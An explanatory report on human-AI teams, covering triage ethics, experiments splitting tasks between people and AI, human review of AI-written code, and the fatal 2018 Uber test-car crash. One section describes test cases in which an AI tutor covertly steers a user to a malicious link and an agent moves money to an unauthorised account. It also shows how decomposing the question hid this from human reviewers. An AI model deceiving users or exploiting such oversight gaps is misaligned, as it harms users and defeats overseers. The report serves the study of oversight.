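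*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models and found that nearly all changed their judgements depending on how a case presented its consequences, how emotional it was and how closely the people in it were related. Human judgements shift with the same factors. A shift alone doesn't show that a model is wrong, because some shifts are reasonable. Most people, for example, think they owe more to their own child than to a stranger.

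Another worry is that a model may give good answers without good reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments. Such a model might do well on familiar dilemmas but fail on a new one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and concludes that current models lack moral competence, if such competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. By that definition, a model could give better answers than any doctor and still not count as competent.

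None of these studies compares a current model with experienced triage doctors assessing real patients. The evidence does not support a general claim that people judge better than models, and on written cases it slightly favours the models.

The case for letting a model decide is therefore serious. In TNO's simulation, health professionals under time pressure skipped the explanations and deferred to laypeople they had mistaken for doctors. A model doesn't get tired, and a public body could test it on thousands of cases and correct it before an emergency. If the model made fewer mistakes than doctors, by standards doctors accept, keeping doctors in charge would deny some patients a bed they should have had, and some of them might die as a result.

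People can accept all of this and still want to keep the decision human, because better judgement does not by itself give anyone authority. A stranger might know better than a patient which operation she should have, but cannot consent to it for her. When reasonable people disagree about whom to save, no test can show that a model's answer is correct, so someone with the right to decide still has to. A patient who loses a bed can also ask a doctor for reasons, raise something the doctor overlooked and perhaps change the decision. Doctors make different mistakes, but if hospitals everywhere used the same model, one moral error would affect patients in all of them.

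Of the three reasons for keeping people in a centaur system, legitimacy therefore supports TNO's designs better than decision quality does. Legitimacy also requires more than a button for overruling the software. The participant never received the librarian's case, so she did not exercise her authority over it, even if the software happened to choose well.

Triage decisions can be legitimate without a doctor weighing every case afresh. In 2020 the Dutch government published a protocol for choosing between patients on non-medical grounds if intensive care ran out of room, and the public debated it openly. A public authority can decide how much age or profession should count, and software can then apply the rule. Van der Waa and colleagues mention favouring patients for their marital status as a bias that ethical guidelines could prohibit. Yet TNO's software let each participant turn a private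 preference for married people into a rule about who got a bed, and a doctor has no more right to impose that preference than the software does.

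## Experiments that split one task between people and AI

Hospitals and armies rarely find out whether their software would do better without people, because they would have to let it decide real cases alone. Researchers can test this in experiments by giving the same questions to people, to AI and to both together. The questions must have known answers, so the experiments can help show whether a centaur system makes better decisions, but not whether a decision is legitimate only if a person makes it.

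### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size (Hedges' g) of 0.64. But they did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

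Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores, divided by their standard deviation (how much scores typically vary). This puts experiments that measured different things, such as accuracy and text quality, on one scale. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. A g of −0.23 puts the average team at about the 41st percentile of the stronger party's scores, where the 50th would be a tie. That loss is small, but an organisation interested only in performance would usually have done better to use the stronger party alone.

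Teams of people and AI did well when the people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and badly when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One group of researchers ran the same experiment with several tasks, including classifying pictures of birds, where people alone got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. AI has improved greatly since 2023 and now outperforms people at more tasks, so teams like these would probably do badly more often today.

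The results also depended on the type of task. Teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, when they chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), but may have done better when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19, confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48). Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to how well teams did.

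A model that is good at a task may not be good at helping someone else with it. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested models working alone and assisting a worker. On five of seven work tasks, the model that did best alone was not the best assistant, and on three tasks the worker did better alone than with help from any model.

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. By mid-2023, researchers had hardly tested the division of labor that advocates of centaur systems usually have in mind.

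### Breaking a question into parts

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested such a division on a wider range of problems. They collected 1,886 questions, on subjects from obscure facts and expert science to whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively. More than 420 online workers answered them without the researchers' AI assistance. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that is weaker than current ones. On the questions about which it was least confident, it then shared the work with people:

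1. GPT-5-mini splits the question into smaller ones, about nine on average, and answers each.
2. It rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1.
3. A person has to answer the parts it rated below 0.8, and may correct the others.
4. GPT-5-mini combines all the answers into one.

The table shows how many questions each arrangement answered correctly, calculated from the percentages that Xu and colleagues report. "People alone" means the majority answer of three people.

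| Type of question | Questions | People alone | AI alone | Split between them | Share of parts sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to search for | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 49% |
| Long texts | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23% |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 33% |
| Expert science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 21% |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 | 5% |
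| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 | 20% |

Splitting the task worked best for facts that people could look up one at a time. A typical question asked for a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events. On these questions, the score with the task split was 10 points higher than that of people alone and also higher than the AI's, though a 10-point difference is two questions.

On long texts, people supplied almost none of the parts, so the AI in effect answered the questions by itself. The combined score was 25 points higher than that of people alone but only equalled the AI's own.

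On expert science questions, the score fell by 42 points. Many of these questions required weighing several constraints at once, and the online workers were not specialists. In some cases GPT-5-mini had at least 90% confidence in every part, requested no human input, and still combined the parts into a wrong answer.

### How splitting a question can hide the problem

When the task of detecting deception was split, all 17 answers were wrong, although people alone had got nine right and the AI alone 14. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned the conversation into ten questions about gardening topics such as weeds and keeping cats away. In another case, an AI agent moved money to an unauthorised account while doing office work. GPT-5-mini produced 14 questions about things such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks,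 and sent none to a person. None of the questions in either case were about whether the tutor or agent was behaving suspiciously.

To recognise deception, a judge has to compare what the user wanted with what the assistant did, and notice where it keeps steering the conversation. Every sentence about weeds can be accurate in a conversation that exists to get someone to click on a link. A person who receives only the sentences about weeds can check them perfectly and learn nothing about the link. (A programmer who reviews an AI's changes to a program one file at a time could miss a problem for the same reason.)

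The model that splits the question also chooses what to ask people, so it won't ask them about anything suspicious that it hasn't detected. Similarly, the software in TNO's triage simulation never passed the librarian's case to the person who was supposed to make the moral decisions. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to ask about the assistant's behaviour instead of its subject. That might fix this fault, but designers would have to know in advance what kind of judgement each case needs.

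In one set of conversations, people caught assistants that tried to manipulate users socially, for example by coaxing out a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. A system that first sorted the threats by type could have sent the social ones to people and the technical ones to the AI.

Xu and colleagues also tried choosing between the person's and the AI's complete answers. Their rules kept the AI's answer unless its confidence was low, and some switched to the person's answer only if the person was also confident. Across 952 test questions, people were right 49.9% of the time, the AI 68.9% and the best combination 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points is about four questions, and the experiment was far too small to distinguish that from chance. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did little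 to identify which ones. On the deception questions it didn't help at all, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

### Assistance that leads people to repeat the AI's errors

A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), used questions chosen to leave more room for people to help. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, most of them related to overseeing AI, such as whether a model was lying or whether a robot's plan was dangerous. Three people answered each question without help, three with one kind of help and three with another.

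Without help, people's majority answer was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3%. They often failed on different questions, so a referee who always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. Sonnet's mistakes were more like those of Google's Gemini than like people's, so pairing the two models would have given such a referee fewer chances to correct one model's mistake with the other's answer. This is a good reason to include people even when they are slightly less accurate than the AI.

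The help took two forms. Some people saw Sonnet's three best answers, in random order and with a reason for each. Others worked through parts of the question with Gemini, which now had to state the overall aim and explain why each part mattered. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with Sonnet's answers and 64.5% with Gemini's help. But among the questions Sonnet had got wrong alone, the share people answered correctly fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. For Gemini, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The number of Sonnet's errors that people could have corrected dropped from about 500 to about 280.

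People made up for this by doing better where the model was right, so the average doesn't show the harm. In a safety check, though, a person is there to catch what the model missed. People recognised 89.7% of a set of dangerous robot plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's answers and 84.9% with Gemini's parts.

The likely cause is automation bias. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and one of its other two was right, people who picked from the list rarely chose the right one, even though they didn't know which was the top answer. In the largest set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work. The radiologists who read chest X-rays with AI instead gave its advice too little weight, so whether people trust AI too much or too little seems to depend on who they are and how they see the advice.

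Shi and colleagues collected the three sets of answers in separate rounds and could not show that they had assigned people at random, so some of the fall may reflect differences between the groups. The earlier study found no fall. When Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two best answers, accuracy rose by 17 points where the AI was right and by 5 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. These results make it fairly clear that seeing a model's answers does little to help people correct its errors, but less clear that it makes them worse at correcting them.

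Software that chose between the answers did not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points lower than the better party scored alone. They suggest testing two remedies next: showing people the evidence a model has found without its conclusion, and asking them for an answer before they see any advice.

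### Consultants who chose how to use AI

Most office workers decide for themselves how to share a task with AI. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment that recorded how 244 staff at Boston Consulting Group did this. According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, the consultants received interview notes and financial data on a fictional company with three brands, and had to write a memo advising its chief executive which brand to invest in. They could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as they liked. The researchers scored each memo on whether it recommended the right brand and how persuasive it was, then sorted the consultants into three groups.

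| | Centaurs | Cyborgs | Self-automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consultants | 14% | 60% | 27% |
| Who decided what to do | Consultant | Consultant | AI |
| Who decided how to do it | Consultant | Largely AI | AI |
| Accuracy | Highest | Lower | Lower |
| Persuasiveness | Higher | Higher | Lowest |
| Skill gained | Knowledge of business | Use of AI | Neither |

"Centaur" has a narrower meaning here than usual. Cyborgs, who worked with the AI in a continuous back-and-forth, would also count as centaurs by the ordinary definition, because they set the goal and had the final say. Nobody let the AI choose what to do and then worked out how to do it themselves, which would have been close to a minotaur.

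In *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, the consultants called centaurs used AI mostly to look up methods and background and to polish their own writing. They did not leave the calculations to it. One asked GPT-4 how to work out a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. A second group, called cyborgs, often asked the AI to check its answers, but it sometimes defended a wrong answer so confidently that they believed it. In the third group, the self-automators, 44% changed nothing in what the AI wrote.

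The researchers did not assign anyone to a group, so the results don't prove that working like a centaur makes people more accurate. Consultants who already knew how to analyse the data had less reason to ask GPT-4 to do it. The centaurs may also have done well only because they relied on GPT-4 less. *Centaurs and Cyborgs* describes an earlier experiment at the same firm in which consultants with AI gave less accurate answers than those without it, though they wrote them up better. A current model would make fewer mistakes in this kind of analysis, which could reduce or reverse the centaurs' advantage.

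A better model may also make people less careful. *Centaurs and Cyborgs* describes an experiment in which recruiters with high-quality AI were less attentive and chose worse applicants than recruiters with poor AI or none.

The differences in skill fit how the consultants used AI, since asking for a formula and applying it gives practice in analysis and pasting all the data into one prompt does not. But a single task is too short to show a lasting change in expertise. The researchers accept that handing over a whole task can make sense when it is routine and the risk is low. They are concerned because 27% of a motivated group, who knew that researchers were watching, did so with a decision that could be costly to get wrong.

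### Who should hand over the work

When people can choose which cases to give to the AI, they often choose badly. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, asked 449 online workers to identify what was in 100 photographs, from ten options each. The AI was an image classifier that was good for its time.

| Arrangement | Photographs identified correctly |
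|---|---|
| People alone | 72% |
| People, who could hand photographs to the AI | 74% |
| AI alone | 77% |
| AI, which could hand photographs to people | 87% |

People who could use the AI did not do significantly better than people who couldn't, and they did worse than the AI alone. They had little reason to avoid using the AI, because the researchers had told them how accurate it was and paid them for every correct answer, including the AI's.

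For each photograph, the AI estimated the probability that its best guess was right, and it handed the photograph to a person if that estimate was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. This can raise overall accuracy even when people are less accurate than the AI on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI correctly identifies 95% of 60 photographs that are easy for it and 50% of 40 that are hard for it. Alone, it gets 57 + 20 = 77 right. If people take the 40 hard ones and get 72% of them right, the total is about 57 + 29 = 86.

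The gain depends on the AI's confidence separating easy cases from hard ones, and on people doing better than the AI on the cases that are hard for the AI. Both conditions held for the photographs. The second failed on the questions that Xu and colleagues selected for low confidence, where people got 35% right and the AI 38%, so handing all of them to people would have slightly lowered accuracy. In the chest X-ray experiment, however, radiologists did better than the AI on the cases where its confidence was low.

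In *Collaboration and delegation between humans and artificial intelligence*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues found that people could not reliably judge their own ability. Among photographs that most people found easy, participants handed the slightly harder ones to the AI more often, as they should. But among photographs that fewer than 70% of people could identify, they handed over the hardest no more often than the rest.

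Teaching people a rule for delegating barely helped. In a second experiment with 453 people, Fügener and colleagues asked everyone to rate their certainty from 1 to 4, and told some to give the AI any photograph they rated below 4. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which could be chance. When a program enforced the rule, accuracy rose by 2.7 points, but this only matched the accuracy of the AI working alone. People were right 87% of the time when fully certain and 43% when least certain, so their ratings were informative on average, but not good enough to identify which photographs the AI should take.

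*Enhancing AI Use* reports an experiment in which people delegated to the AI more often, and chose better cases to delegate, when they were told beforehand how certain it was and afterwards whether it had been right. Either piece of information alone had no effect or made the results worse. Feedback on whether the AI was right is hard to provide in many real jobs because the outcome comes late or never, as with the cancers that breast screening misses.

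Letting the AI hand over cases avoids much of this training, but the 87% figure comes from favourable conditions. Fügener and colleagues calculated it afterwards by combining the classifier's answers with those of people who had labelled all 100 photographs without knowing about any AI. Workers who received only hard photographs all day might tire or give up more easily.

Under this rule, people also never see the cases in which the AI is confident and wrong. Such cases were common in the deception tests by Xu and colleagues. In one set, GPT-5-mini was right only 59% of the time but remained highly confident, so people would not have seen most of its mistakes. An organisation that lets AI choose which cases people see therefore also needs people to check a random sample of the cases the AI keeps. If the AI is wrong in 5% of those it keeps, checking 200 should find about ten errors. People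 could then estimate the error rate, but they would still miss the errors in the unchecked cases.

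## Software written by AI and reviewed by people

In many software companies, AI now does most of the work before a person sees any of it. A programmer describes what a program should do, and an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, writes the code, runs tests and fixes what fails. A person then reviews the proposed changes, called a pull request, and decides whether to merge them into the program. Nominally, this is a centaur system with a human in the loop.

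Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes 90% of the company's code. Anthropic is an extreme case because it sells a coding agent. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in mid-2026 this agent made 4.5% of public commits (saved changes) on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests (proposed changes) to open-source AI projects. This is a minimum, because AI use often leaves no trace.

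Of 2,590 developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 82% had used AI to help them review code.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

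AI may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose use did not change in the same months, and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everyone at once, perhaps because models improved or perhaps for other reasons. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

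The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The table, calculated from He and colleagues' percentages, shows what happened to the pull requests.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
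| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of reviews with comments grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Most of the extra work was approved without comment or had no human review. Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but it's impossible to tell from the records how many did. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%, and the company began to approve some automatically.

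AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision, which suggests that they were waiting for reviewers rather than that the code was worse. The company's overall delays eventually shortened because more changes bypassed human reviewers, but changes that received comments still took longer than before the surge.

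Other programmers report the same pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they have had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. The Next Web reports that human review has become the main constraint at Anthropic.

### What a steady revert rate shows

Programmers can revert, or undo, a merged change that causes trouble. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, even though human reviewers commented on a much smaller share of the code. If their comments had been preventing many reverts, the share of reverts should have risen. Perhaps AI reviewers caught the same defects, or the AI-written code had fewer defects, or human review had never caught many.

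He and colleagues treat the result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Programmers revert a change only after someone has noticed a problem and traced it to that change, so an undiscovered security hole does not lead to a revert, and neither does code that works today but that nobody will understand in a year. Programmers can also fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. They estimate that bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests, but the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or new.

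The share of changes that were reverted held steady while the total number of changes grew, so reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4. A customer whose software breaks more often does not benefit from the company also shipping more changes that worked.

### More code than finished software

Pull requests are only an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. With all generations of tools combined, AI raised the number of commits by 180%, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions of a program) by 30%. The effect of each kind of tool also shrank at later stages:

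| Increase after 21 to 30 weeks | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. For a single stage in which code and effort have equal weight (an invented simplification), the formula is:

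output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling both raises output to 2. Doubling the code alone raises it to 1.21, and even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26.

Demirer and colleagues inferred the elasticity from the shrinking gains and did not measure how long reviewers took. Some of the shrinkage may instead come from teams putting more into each release, since a team that releases a new version every month can double what goes into each one without releasing more often. The researchers therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

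These data leave out software that companies write for internal use or sell to other businesses. The company studied by He and colleagues sells software to other businesses, but they did not measure how much its customers gained from the doubled output.

### Less time for each change, or fewer changes read

Suppose a team's reviewers have ten hours a week for 20 changes, or 30 minutes for each. If AI doubles the number of changes to 40 and the reviewers' hours stay the same, they can spend 15 minutes on each change or leave 20 unread. Any compromise between the two has to satisfy:

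share of changes reviewed × time per reviewed change = total review time / number of changes

At the company with 802 developers, the number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1. If each reviewer spent as many hours as before, total review time grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the average review time per change, counting unreviewed changes, fell to 48% of its earlier value. The drop in the share of changes that people reviewed, from 89% to 68%, explains only part of this. The time per reviewed change must also have fallen by more than a third, although the typical change had become longer. He and colleagues did not measure hours, and reviewers may have limited this fall by working more.

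How fast reviewers find defects determines whether they should read every change quickly or half of them properly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four of the 40 changes contain a serious defect and that a 30-minute review finds 60% of such defects. Reviewing a random half of the changes for 30 minutes each would catch 1.2 defects on average. Reviewing all of them for 15 minutes each would catch 1.6 if the shorter review finds 40% of serious defects, but only 0.8 if it finds 20% because the reviewer needs most of the time just to understand the change.

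### People who checked and still missed the defect

An experiment on supervising agents suggests that hurried reviews may miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short tasks each. A coding agent wrote the program for each task, and participants could read, change and test the program before handing it over. They could also question the agent. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a "silent" defect that passed the check. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

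They distinguished three kinds of oversight:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. The researchers asked participants to rate their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what people visibly do to check, such as reading code, running tests and asking the agent questions.
- **Effective oversight** is whether people find the defect and fix it.

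Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. Most of the failures came after some checking:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages.)

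One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or trying a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. To find it, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the total was not zero. Many participants asked the agent to check its own work, which left the agent to decide what might be wrong.

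Participants' confidence did not predict their success. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the silent defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing the same person's work on different tasks. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of that difference is the time it takes to repair a defect, so it doesn't prove that longer reviews would have caught the defects they missed.

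A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the difference is only suggestive.

Reviewers who were better at programming fixed more of the silent defects, but experience with AI agents did not help. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Companies therefore need reviewers who can program well, and those reviewers may lose that skill if agents write all their code.

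The tasks were short, and the researchers had planted the defects, which varied greatly in difficulty. Professional reviewers know their own programs better and have more to lose from a mistake, but they also face much longer changes. The distinction between the kinds of oversight still applies to them. The comments and approvals that He and colleagues counted are behavioural oversight, and a company could meet a target for them without catching any more defects.

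### Where to spend limited review time

One solution is to hire or retrain more reviewers. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer recommends moving resources towards the late stages of development. The company with 802 developers could probably have afforded more review. By April 2026 it was spending $856 a month per developer on one AI coding tool, or about $19 per pull request. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour (an invented figure), the same money would buy more than 11 minutes of review per pull request.

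When reviewers still can't read everything properly, they could concentrate on the work where AI is least reliable. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, developed a method for this. It builds on a classical rule from statistics, by which the number of human checks on each kind of task should be proportional to:

√(importance × difficulty / cost of a check)

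Difficulty here means how much human answers still vary after accounting for the AI's prediction. A kind of task that is four times as difficult gets twice as many checks. The difficulties are unknown at the start, so the method estimates them from the human answers as they come in.

In a simulation, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer checks than spreading them evenly to reach the same accuracy. In a real survey of 68 questions, it needed at most 4.5% fewer, even though the hardest question was about ten times as difficult as the easiest. The method helps little when all tasks are about equally difficult.

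Ye and colleagues used the method to get accurate averages and did not test it on code. A code reviewer instead has to find the particular change that contains a defect. A company could still use a similar method to estimate how often AI makes mistakes in different kinds of change, and then send reviewers more of the kinds with the highest error rates.

Reviewers don't seem to focus where AI is currently least reliable. In the open-source projects studied for *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little stake in the existing code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, whereas the opposite was true of code written without AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of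 AI, but less than 30% of those from "fleet operators", contributors who showed signs of heavy automation. People had reviewed only about half of that group's work even before coding agents came into use, so AI explains only part of the gap.

Reviewers should consider how much harm a defect would do as well as how likely it is. A 1% chance of a fault that costs $50,000 is an expected loss of $500, while a 10% chance of one that costs $1,000 is an expected loss of $100. A reviewer who has time to read only one of these changes, and is equally likely to find either fault, should read the first. Some harms, such as a leak of patients' records, have no agreed price, and deciding how much they matter is the ethical judgement in this system. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and to monitor which code people no longer read.

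AI reviewers could do more of the work of predicting whether code will fail, leaving people to decide whether the company wants the change. But He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate AI reviewers. Shi and colleagues' comparison of Sonnet and Gemini suggests that an AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. Checking an AI reviewer's comments also takes time, and 89% of developers in the *Level Up!* survey said they check them.

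A company can find out which of these methods works for it by measuring effective oversight directly, much as Dissanayake and colleagues did. It could plant known defects in practice code changes that never reach customers and count how many its reviewers find. If the reviewers read carefully and still miss most of the defects, more time would do little good, and the company should first teach them to design tests that expose such defects.

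## Who is held responsible: a test-car death and European law

A programmer who approves a faulty change can usually undo it the next day, but someone supervising a self-driving car has only seconds to act, and a mistake can kill. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged only one person, Rafaela Vasquez, who sat behind the wheel as a human on the loop, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

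### What the software perceived

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Path it predicted for her |
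|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

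The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating a woman walking across the road as something that had just appeared. It could predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software could not avoid Herzberg without braking harder than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies, to give the software time to rule out a false alarm and the driver time to act, but the car did not alert Vasquez when the delay began. When it ended, the software still could not avoid a collision within the braking limit. Uber had designed the software to alert the driver and slow the car gently in that case, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. Vasquez turned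 the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber's engineers had therefore made an ethical judgement long before that night. They accepted some risk of braking too late to avoid unnecessary hard braking, and relied on the driver to intervene when the software didn't brake in time. They also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever their own software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

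### What the driver and the company did

While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start a response that prevented the crash.

Records from a streaming service show that Vasquez's account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet's data show no interaction at that time. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If that is true,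 she was still looking away from the road, but for work.

Uber had made such a lapse more likely. Until autumn 2017 each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on how the software behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Vasquez had driven the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. The Patriot crews had shown that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Vasquez also no longer had a colleague to talk to or to notice where she was looking.

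The company also filmed every driver but seldom reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in late 2017. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

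The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine. By law the agency does not assign blame, but readers can easily mistake "probable cause" for a verdict.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that alerts drivers who look away for several seconds. It also changed the software to remember an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg.

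### How the driver and Uber fared in law

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days, on undisclosed terms (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). Arizona's governor stopped Uber's tests in the state. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons and returned Vasquez's case for further investigation.

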